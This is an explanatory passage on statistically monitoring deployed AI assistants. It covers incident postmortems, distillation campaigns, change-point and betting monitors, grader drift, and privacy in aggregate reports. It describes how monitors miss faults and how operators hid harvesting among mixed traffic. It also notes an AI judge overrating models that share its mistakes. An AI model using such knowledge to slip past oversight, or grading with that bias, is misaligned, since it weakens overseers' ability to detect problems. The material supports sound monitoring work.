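An update that makes the assistant more cautious, a flu outbreak, and one person with many accounts could each raise the share of answers that advise seeing a doctor. Breaking the data down in several ways helps to tell these causes apart:

| Common cause | Effect on answers after matching on the question | Where the rise appears |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | Remains | In the model versions, products or platforms that received the change |
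| An event in the world | Mostly disappears | In all versions and in rival assistants, often more in some regions |
| One operator behind many accounts | Mostly disappears | In a limited set of accounts |

Matching on the question means comparing only answers to the same kind of question, or using a probe panel. This removes most of the effect of the flu outbreak, because the outbreak mainly changes what people ask. But an assistant that searches the web may find new health advice and answer an old question differently, in which case rival assistants with search should change at about the same time. Matching also removes most of an operator's effect on the answers, so an analyst looking for an operator has to study how questions are correlated across accounts.

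Comparing platforms can show that a fault lies in the serving system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. On Anthropic's own platform, the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. All three platforms offered the same model, so the model or an event in the world is unlikely to explain differences this large.

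Anthropic's staff still struggled to find the cause. Two other bugs overlapped with the routing error and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change that day to how requests were distributed among servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Ten bad answers could therefore come from one user, and an analyst who treated them as ten independent reports would overestimate how many users the fault affected.

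Overlapping changes caused similar confusion in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. From March 26 a bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16 the company added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. None of them affected the API, which suggested that the cause was in the product around the model. Charting each product and model version separately and marking the dates of known changes makes overlapping changes easier to tell apart.

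### Shuffling dates and users

The variance formula assumes one answer per user and the same p for everyone. Real users differ in their habits and in how often they write, so building the baseline by shuffling the data is safer, as in the two-sample permutation test.

To test for a common influence on particular days, the analyst shifts each user's history by a random number of days, moving any days that run past the end to the beginning. This keeps each user's habits and largely preserves the order of their conversations, but breaks the alignment between users. The analyst then recomputes the variance of the daily rate, and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. In the example with 100,000 users, 30 days of real data would fluctuate by about 104 answers a day, while nearly all the shuffled versions would fluctuate by 23 to 40. Shifting by whole weeks keeps weekends aligned, so that an ordinary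 weekly rhythm doesn't count as a common influence. The analyst should match on the question before running the test, because otherwise a news event that changes what people ask will produce the same excess variance.

Shuffling users tests whether the accounts in a particular group are unusually correlated. Suppose 200 accounts share a payment card. The analyst draws many random groups of 200 accounts with the same mix of dates and question types, and measures how strongly the accounts in each group correlate. If the real group is more correlated than nearly all the random ones, its members share something beyond dates and question types. The test is valid only if the analyst chose the group for a reason unrelated to the measure. Accounts that a clustering algorithm grouped for their similar requests will be more alike than random accounts, so the test should then use a different signal or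 later data.

### Networks of accounts

Tamkin and colleagues report a case in which correlation between accounts exposed abuse that no single conversation revealed. Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. Asking for keywords is an ordinary marketing task, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. A few authorised staff examined the accounts and concluded that they formed an automated network using the free version of Claude to produce spam designed to rank highly in search results. Anthropic removed the accounts because such coordinated abuse does break its rules.

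Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure. Anthropic generally does not remove an account for a single violation of its rule against sexual content, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Several of the networks Clio found used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. Clio grouped them because it compares summaries of what users want. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off Clio's normal minimum cluster sizes and lets authorised staff link the results to accounts, but it never bans an account automatically because of a cluster alone.

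Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes coordination on a larger scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. According to the report, three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One typical prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

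The signals Anthropic lists fall into two groups. The first consists of traffic patterns: large volumes of requests aimed at a few valuable abilities, repetitive prompt structures, and synchronised timing. The second links accounts regardless of what they asked, through evidence such as shared payment methods, related internet addresses, and technical details of the requests. Anthropic relied mainly on the second group to attribute the campaigns to particular companies. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary users also try new models, so such a switch is evidence of coordination only if it is faster or more uniform than theirs.

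The report contains no account-level data that an outsider could check, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards have cut data harvesting by 90 to 99%. However, a provider can count only the harvesting it detects, so this figure would exclude any campaign that passed for ordinary use.

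Correlation between users' requests can reveal a cluster without identifying who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt that began in July 2026 to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests over two days, or about four each. OpenAI then found related patterns among more than 15,000 users. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not say whether a single actor was behind all the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

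### A thousand students or one person

A thousand students asking an assistant for help with the same assignment can look like one operator using a thousand accounts to collect answers on the same subject. The wording of the requests may mislead, because many students will paste in the assignment word for word, whereas a careful operator will vary the wording. Timing is also ambiguous, because students tend to send requests around the same time before a deadline. Links between accounts can mislead too, since a university may pay for all its students' accounts and connect them through one network. An operator may exploit this resemblance. Anthropic's February report lists educational accounts among the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

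The accounts' other activity is more informative. Outside their conversations about the assignment, the students should have little in common except their timetable, because they have different courses, jobs and worries. The operator's accounts may have no other conversations, or those conversations may also be correlated, for example if all the accounts switch to a new subject on the same day. The analyst can test for this correlation by shuffling users, using random groups of accounts of similar age and region as the baseline.

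An operator can defeat this test by mixing in other people's requests. Anthropic describes one proxy network (a service that resells access to AI models) that managed over 20,000 accounts and hid distillation among unrelated customer requests. Tom's Hardware reports another case, in which Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. If the customers were real people with their own questions, the content would be about as varied as ordinary traffic, even though one organisation controlled the accounts. Payment, network and registration records would then be the main evidence linking the accounts.

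A mistake about the students would probably affect many of them at once. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1% for its newer safeguards. If that rate applied to accounts and errors were independent, a class of 1,000 would have fewer than one mistake on average. But the students share whatever features caused the mistake, so a system with the same average rate could block nearly all the students in one class and almost none in the others.

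Matching on the question largely removes the effect of both groups, so someone who only wants to know whether the assistant's answers have changed doesn't need to distinguish the students from the operator. The distinction matters for enforcing rules and for estimating how many people an answer reaches, since the students are a thousand readers and the operator is one.

### Agreement between models from different companies

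Correlation can also extend across assistants. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, users who consult several of them get less independent advice than they think. Here the answers vary over questions instead of days. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, because two good models will agree on correct answers anyway. They used existing results from two public leaderboards:

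| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared features. On HELM, accuracy was associated with a larger difference in agreement than sharing a company was. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

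The random baseline is too low, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If models that err choose one of three wrong options 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, two independent models that both err will choose the same option 66% of the time, which is more than the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a baseline matched on the question. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They estimated the agreement to expect by chance from the pair's error rates and from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided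 on the same questions. They then calculated

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Similarity in meaning between two models' answers to a separate set of open-ended questions did little to predict shared mistakes. The average κ was about 0.14 for both the most similar and the least similar pairs. A measure based on how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts predicted shared mistakes better, with κ falling from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer and subtracted what the shuffled texts could explain, to keep simple character frequencies from driving this result.

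Even this baseline is imperfect. It partly removes mistakes that all language models share, since the other models help to set it. But it uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for everyone probably raise κ. We would need human answers to the same questions to tell whether a mistake is typical of language models or of anyone who attempts the question.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasters would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The paper contrasts 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. A fair comparison needs human forecasts of the same events, because measuring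 forecasts against the same outcomes can itself make their errors correlate. For example, two people who answer 50% to every yes-or-no question will have perfectly correlated errors even if they have never met.

Taking a majority vote across models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors probably contributed, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones could have too. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on about 98.7% of them.

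Shared errors also affect monitoring, because many of the methods described earlier use one language model to label another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company even more. Using a judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so people still need to check a sample of the labels.

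## False alarms and missed shifts

Suppose a provider sorts its assistant's answers into 1,000 clusters and tests each cluster's share every day at the 1% level. If the assistant never changes, the provider will still get about 10 false alarms a day, or 300 a month. Suppose also that one cluster a month really shifts, and the test catches such a shift 80% of the time. In an average month the provider gets 0.8 real alerts and about 300 false ones. Only about 0.3% of its alerts are real, so the staff who have to investigate them will soon stop doing so.

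The 1% describes how often an unchanged cluster raises an alarm. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare real shifts are:

share of alerts that are real = (real shifts × power) / (real shifts × power + tests of unchanged clusters × error rate)

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes real shifts harder to detect. Testing a thousand clusters daily for 30 days makes 30,000 tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, each test must run at a level of 0.05 / 30,000, or about 1 in 600,000. A cluster's share then has to move by 4.79 standard errors to raise an alarm, instead of 2.58 at the 1% level. If the uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift on a given day, the corrected test has a 9% chance. Raising that to 80% takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

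A provider can also keep the 1% test and confirm each alert by retesting the flagged clusters on the next day's answers at the 0.1% level. This delays alerts by a day.

| Rule | False alerts a month | Chance of catching the shift | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% test | 300 | 80% | 0.3% |
| Bonferroni, same number of answers | 0.05 | 9% | 63% |
| Bonferroni, 2.7 times as many answers | 0.05 | 80% | 94% |
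| 1% test, then 0.1% test the next day | 0.3 | 44% | 59% |

The table gives each shift one chance. A lasting shift would get more on later days, so the true detection rates are higher.

The Bonferroni correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on each other, and here they are dependent because one cluster's share can only rise if another's falls. The Šidák correction sets the level of each of k tests to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), which is very slightly more lenient. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that the Šidák correction requires independent tests.

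The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more permissive. The analyst sorts the day's p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/k, and raises an alert for it and every smaller one. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of alerts that are false at or below q. That suits days when many clusters shift at once, such as the day of a model release. But on a day when nothing has changed, every alert is false, and the procedure only limits the chance of raising any to q. With q at 10%, the provider would get false alerts on about three days a month, compared with one real shift.

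These calculations also assume independent answers, so correlation between users would produce more false alarms.

### Significant but tiny changes

Large samples also trigger unwanted alerts for changes that are real but trivial. Suppose a phrase appears in 1.00% of a million answers one month and 1.05% of a million answers the next. The standard error of the difference is about 0.014 percentage points, so the rise of 0.05 points is 3.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0005. The phrase has almost certainly become more common, but only by one additional answer in every 2,000.

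The analyst should decide how large a change matters and test whether the change exceeds that margin. A stricter significance level would not solve the problem, because a large enough sample would still make a tiny change significant. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the rise to 1.05% would raise no alarm, however many answers the provider collected. Choosing the margin requires judgement about consequences. A rise of 0.05 points in the share of answers that use a figure of speech is harmless, but the same rise in the share that recommend a dangerous dose of medicine would be an emergency.

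### Why repeating a test breaks its guarantee

A 5% error rate applies to one test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed beforehand. If the analyst instead tests each day's answers at the 5% level for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. If the analyst pools all the answers so far and retests the growing sample each time, that chance rises more slowly. It is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches certainty if the testing never stops, because random fluctuations eventually carry the total past any fixed number of standard errors. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes more generally that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when people can stop or act at any time.

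In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a realistic setting, monitoring an AI grader that scores an assistant's answers. Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers and repeatedly applied an ordinary significance test at the 5% level to the most recent scores, which Li describes as standard industry practice. When the grader did not change, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. In streams where the grader did change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

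One response is to set the threshold so high that random variation rarely reaches it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes hourly checks of 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months, or roughly 375,000 comparisons. Testing at the 1% level would have produced several thousand alarms by chance alone. The researchers flagged a change only when the test statistic exceeded an absolute minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes. The rule probably produced few false alarms, but the number is unknown because none of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. The rule also compared each day with the day before, so it would miss a shift that built up slowly.

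### Change-point detection

Statisticians originally developed change-point detection for factories. It assumes that the data follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the goal is to raise an alarm soon after that moment. Xie proposes the same approach for deployed language models. The monitor computes a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time that statistic exceeds a threshold, which the analyst sets from the system's normal behaviour.

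The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let z_t be the number of standard errors by which day t's figure exceeds the baseline. Starting from S₀ = 0, the monitor computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back towards 0 when nothing has changed. If a phrase's share stands 1.5 standard errors above its baseline every day, no single day passes a test at the 5% level, which requires 1.96. But the sum grows by 1 each day and exceeds a threshold of 4 on the fifth. A second sum with the sign of z_t reversed detects falls.

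Two averages describe such a monitor. The average run length is the time it runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) relates the first to the familiar error rate. An average run length of 100 steps corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. Textbook values for a monitor that watches for both rises and falls, with independent days and normally distributed errors, show the trade-off:

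| Rule | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect a shift of 1 standard error | Average days to detect a shift of 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if one day is more than 3 standard errors off | 370 | 44 | 6.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

If each of 1,000 clusters gives a false alarm every 465 days on average, together they produce about two a day. Reducing that to one a month requires an average run length of 30,000 days per cluster. Raising h to about 9 achieves this, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard error grows only from 10 days to about 19. CUSUM can reduce false alarms this much and still detect a lasting shift because it adds up small daily deviations.

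Leong found a similar pattern in simulated scores from a safety classifier, a model that rates how harmful each prompt is. Leong replaced a share of ordinary prompts with harmful ones and compared CUSUM with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the latest 100 scores. CUSUM reached 80% detection when 4% of prompts were replaced, compared with 20% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but it took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm. The setup somewhat favours both methods, since each started at the exact moment of the change and the harmful scores came from a fitted curve. It is unclear how CUSUM behaves when ordinary traffic is more varied. In one run it raised false alarms on nearly every unchanged stream, but in another the false-alarm rate hardly changed, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

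### Testing by betting

Testing by betting guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm, however often the provider checks the data. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers about unhappiness at work have so far recommended a counsellor, and the provider wants to detect a rise.

1. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before it reads the next answer, it chooses a bet that breaks even on average if nothing has changed. For example, the wealth doubles if the answer recommends a counsellor and shrinks to 8/9 if it doesn't. This is fair because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.
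3. It reads the answer and updates the wealth.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%.

If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs and however often people check it. This result is called Ville's inequality. If bettors start with 1 and stop on reaching 20, their average wealth can't rise above 1, because the bets are fair. Wealth is never negative, so if more than one bettor in 20 reached 20, the average would be higher than 1. If the true share has risen to 20%, the wealth typically grows by about 4.5% per answer and reaches 20 after about 70 answers.

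The general form, which *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies to decisions about model updates, is

W_n = Π_i [1 + λ_i (Z_i − δ)]

Here W_n is the wealth after n steps, Z_i is the measurement at step i, and λ_i is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier steps. The wealth grows reliably only if the measurements exceed δ on average. In the example, δ is the old share of 0.1 and λ_i is 10/9. Setting δ higher tests for a change large enough to matter, which also solves the problem of trivial alerts.

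Late changes are a weakness of the simple version. While nothing changes, a bettor who keeps making the bet in the example usually loses money, and after 1,000 unchanged answers the wealth is typically around 10⁻¹⁶. If the share then rises to 20%, it takes about 830 answers just to get back to 1. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a monitor that adds a new unit of wealth at every step and tracks the total:

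M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) (1 + λ_t r_t)

The return r_t measures how much more the new text displays the suspected change than the average text from before any change. Wealth that entered recently has had little time to shrink, so a late change takes no more answers to detect than an early one. However, the guarantee is weaker, because an alarm threshold of 1/α now ensures only that the average run length is at least 1/α. Limiting false alarms to an average of at most one per million answers requires a threshold of a million. In the counsellor example, the monitor would still need only about 300 answers after the change to reach that threshold.

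In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 30 stored texts from before the change were enough to keep the average run length at its intended level. One stream was restaurant reviews, in which the share mentioning the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. Among the monitors that revised their bets, the fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews. One fixed monitor was slow even though it was given a written description of the true change in advance, because the direction between two phrases' embeddings represented the change poorly. On the notes from medical visits, embeddings worked better than questions, probably because an update had altered the notes' whole structure.

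A guarantee against false alarms does not ensure that a monitor detects anything. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a bettor who never stakes anything. The bettor's wealth stays at 1, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Betting monitors are also not always faster than older methods. When Leong gave a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor and a betting monitor the same 500 reference scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor was faster on average in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and shift, but its threshold held only for streams of the length used to set it. Leong also found that the betting guarantee weakens when the baseline is an estimate. False alarms occurred in at most 0.8% of simulated streams with a known baseline, but the rate reached 4.5% for one classifier when the baseline was estimated from 500 scores.

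A monitor set to raise few false alarms can miss nearly all real changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks for changes within single streams of sessions or dialogue turns, which are much shorter than a provider's traffic. In one replay, the best detector held to a 5% false-alarm rate raised an alarm after 6.7% of the changes, barely more than chance. One of the paper's standard detectors never raised an alarm because the code left out a term. A monitor that raises no alarms because of a bug looks the same as one watching a stable system, which is another reason to test monitors with known changes.

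### When the measuring instrument changes

A statistically sound alarm can still mislead if the embedding model or AI grader changed and the assistant did not. A new version of an embedding model can give the same text entirely different numbers. If an analyst compares stored embeddings of March's answers with a new version's embeddings of June's, the maximum mean discrepancy may be enormous even if every answer is identical. As with Clio's summaries, the analyst needs to use the same version for both months, which is possible only if someone kept the texts. To detect a change in the embedding model, the analyst can embed a few hundred fixed texts every day and compare the results with their original embeddings. The cosine similarity should stay almost exactly at 1.

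AI graders are harder to check because their scores can shift slightly and only for some answers. Li uses anchors, which are old answers that people have already scored. The current grader regularly rescores them, mixed in with its normal work. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, a shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores can come only from the grader. One betting process tracks this gap, while others track the scores of new answers. If only the new answers' scores fall, the assistant is the likely cause. If the gap also shifts, before or soon after the main alarm, Li's rule is to attribute the alarm to the grader.

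Li tested this by replacing the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded most criteria more leniently, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth answer, the method identified the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth answer, it identified the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams. A classical change-point detector with a carefully set threshold raised them in 3 to 8%, but detected the lenient grader in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

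A stricter grader is more dangerous because it makes a healthy assistant look worse. Li prompted the original grader to give top marks only to flawless work. The rule waited for another 300 answers after the main alarm to see whether the anchors moved, but it still wrongly identified the assistant as the cause in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset. It made no such errors on the second. In half of the runs the assistant had also become worse, yet identifying only the grader still counted as correct. So after fixing the grader, the provider should score the recent answers again before concluding that the assistant is fine.

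### Comparing an unchanged system with itself

The most direct way to learn a monitor's false-alarm rate is to run the whole procedure on two samples from a system that has not changed. The measured rate then includes the effect of noise that formulas leave out, such as rounding differences between servers, which can make unmodified copies of one model give different results. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes comparing each of five original models with itself 1,000 times, with the test prompts mixed among random other requests to imitate a busy server.

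A monitor can raise many more false alarms when the prompts it sees differ from those used to set its threshold. Leong first set a threshold using one collection of harmless prompts, and 4.3% of unchanged streams set off the alarm. On a mixture that also contained ordinary conversations, code and creative writing, the rate was 23.4%, although all of the prompts scored as harmless. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. A provider that calibrates its monitor on a narrow test set should likewise expect more false alarms on production traffic.

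Setting an accurate threshold also requires enough unchanged streams. In Leong's main experiment, each threshold was meant to produce false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams, but the actual rates for the four classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Each threshold was based on only 50 unchanged streams, so it depended largely on the one or two most extreme. Estimating a 3% rate well takes many hundreds of streams.

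The system assumed to be unchanged must also be stable. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the baseline dialogues got worse on their own as they grew longer. For one of the measures, most detectors then had no threshold that met the 5% target.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Missed shifts are harder to count than false alarms because they trigger no alert. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems and judged 53% to be silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and includes only failures that became public, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

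Anthropic reported that an error began sending some requests to the wrong servers on August 5, 2025, at first affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users started to complain in early August, but the company could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

Deployments on August 25 and 26 added two more faults. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so a reply to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The other exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding that bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem that had made it necessary. The bug came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were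 on.

The routine load-balancing change of August 29 then made the routing error more common, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% on August 31. Over the whole period, about 30% of active users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when the complaints persisted. It fixed the routing on September 4, and the fix reached the last platform on September 18.

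Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and trying changes on small groups first. It says these failed because its evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

### How small faults disappear in the average

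Overall averages probably had little chance of revealing the first fault, because unaffected traffic diluted its effect. As with partial substitution, a fault that affects a fraction f of traffic moves the average only f times as far as one that affects all of it, so detecting it takes about 1/f² times as many answers. That is about 39 times as many for 16% of traffic and 15,625 times as many for 0.8%.

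Suppose a fault lowers the score of each affected answer by 0.4 standard deviations. If it affected every answer, comparing about 100 answers from before the fault with 100 from after would detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it affected 16% of answers, the test would need about 3,800 from each period, and at 0.8% it would need about 1.5 million. A provider has that many conversations but may not want to pay a grader to read them. At 0.8%, the overall average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations, so any small change in users' questions would hide the effect.

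Splitting the traffic can undo the dilution. Suppose the provider divides its answers into 125 equal groups by server, and the fault affects every answer in one group, or 0.8% of the total, and none in the others. About 240 answers per group are then enough to detect it, even with a Bonferroni correction for 125 tests. That is 30,000 answers per period instead of 1.5 million. Similarly, when quality fell mildly for only one topic in Li's simulations, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the fall, but one that pooled all topics never did at any of the budgets tried. Splitting helps only if the fault is concentrated in some of the groups. Dividing the traffic by country would have left the routing error as diluted as before, unless routing differed by region.

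Another approach is to look for something that almost never happens normally. If a fault puts Thai characters into one English answer in 10,000, and they otherwise practically never appear there, a sample of 30,000 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. The required sample then grows only in proportion to 1/f, where f is the fraction of answers affected. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such checks work for faults that someone can describe in advance, but not for a slight change in tone or opinion, which has no comparable marker.

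The company also promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. That should catch errors that arise only in the live system, like the misrouting. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, so the evaluations will need thresholds that account for it.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's later postmortem on Claude Code shows that much of this problem remained. Users began reporting worse answers in early March 2026. The company again struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem. The three causes described earlier escaped notice in different ways.

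Anthropic knew about the first one. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits, and its tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The tests may well have measured the difference correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered.

The second cause, the bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Finding the root cause took over a week. Tests that start a fresh session each time cannot trigger this kind of bug.

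The third cause, the system prompt instruction, limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it was from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, comparing two separate sets of 500 tasks would detect it less than a fifth of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,800 tasks in each set, or fewer if both versions of the prompt were tested on the same tasks.

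Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every system prompt change and to introduce risky changes gradually. Gradual release makes a fault harder to see in total traffic, because only a small fraction of users have the new version at first. The provider can avoid this dilution by assigning those users at random and comparing the answers they receive directly with those everyone else receives.

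## Privacy and what aggregate reports can leak

To look for shifts across its users, a provider has to process their conversations, some of which mention names, illnesses or unannounced business plans. The usual safeguard is to report only aggregate results, such as the number of conversations in a cluster and a short description of what they have in common, but even a report on thousands of conversations can expose one person.

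An aggregate report leaks private information most obviously when the model that describes a cluster copies an email address or a company's name from one conversation. A description can also be so specific that a reader who already knows someone's age and home town recognises her and learns something new, such as her diagnosis. Readers can work out hidden numbers by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report hides the remaining category because it is too small, a reader can work out that it holds one conversation. Readers can also subtract one report's numbers from the next. If a running total of users who have ever asked about a disease falls by one just after someone deletes her account, she was probably among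 them.

An attacker may also have written some of the conversations. A minimum cluster size of 50 conversations offers little protection if the attacker wrote 49 of them.

### Clio's privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to keep private information out of its reports. They count information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio has four layers of protection:

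1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out names, locations and other identifying details.
2. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster sees only the summaries, and it too has instructions to omit private information.
4. Another model, the auditor, rates each cluster description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes descriptions rated 1 or 2. A rating of 3 means that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which Tamkin and colleagues consider acceptable.

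To test these layers, they had the auditor rate the data at several stages for a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude. (Their list of experiments gives 25,000 for the same test.) About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They also tested the auditor separately on 1,237 descriptions, about half with fictional private details added, and it was right 98% of the time.

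The test shows that ordinary conversations rarely leak when nobody is trying to make them leak. But the auditor produced the results, so any kind of leak it fails to recognise would have been recorded as no leak.

### CanaryBench

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured the danger of quoting conversations in published summaries. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" in them at a rate of 60%. A canary is a made-up string, such as an email address or phone number, that a program can later search for in the summaries. The attacker in this test reads only those summaries.

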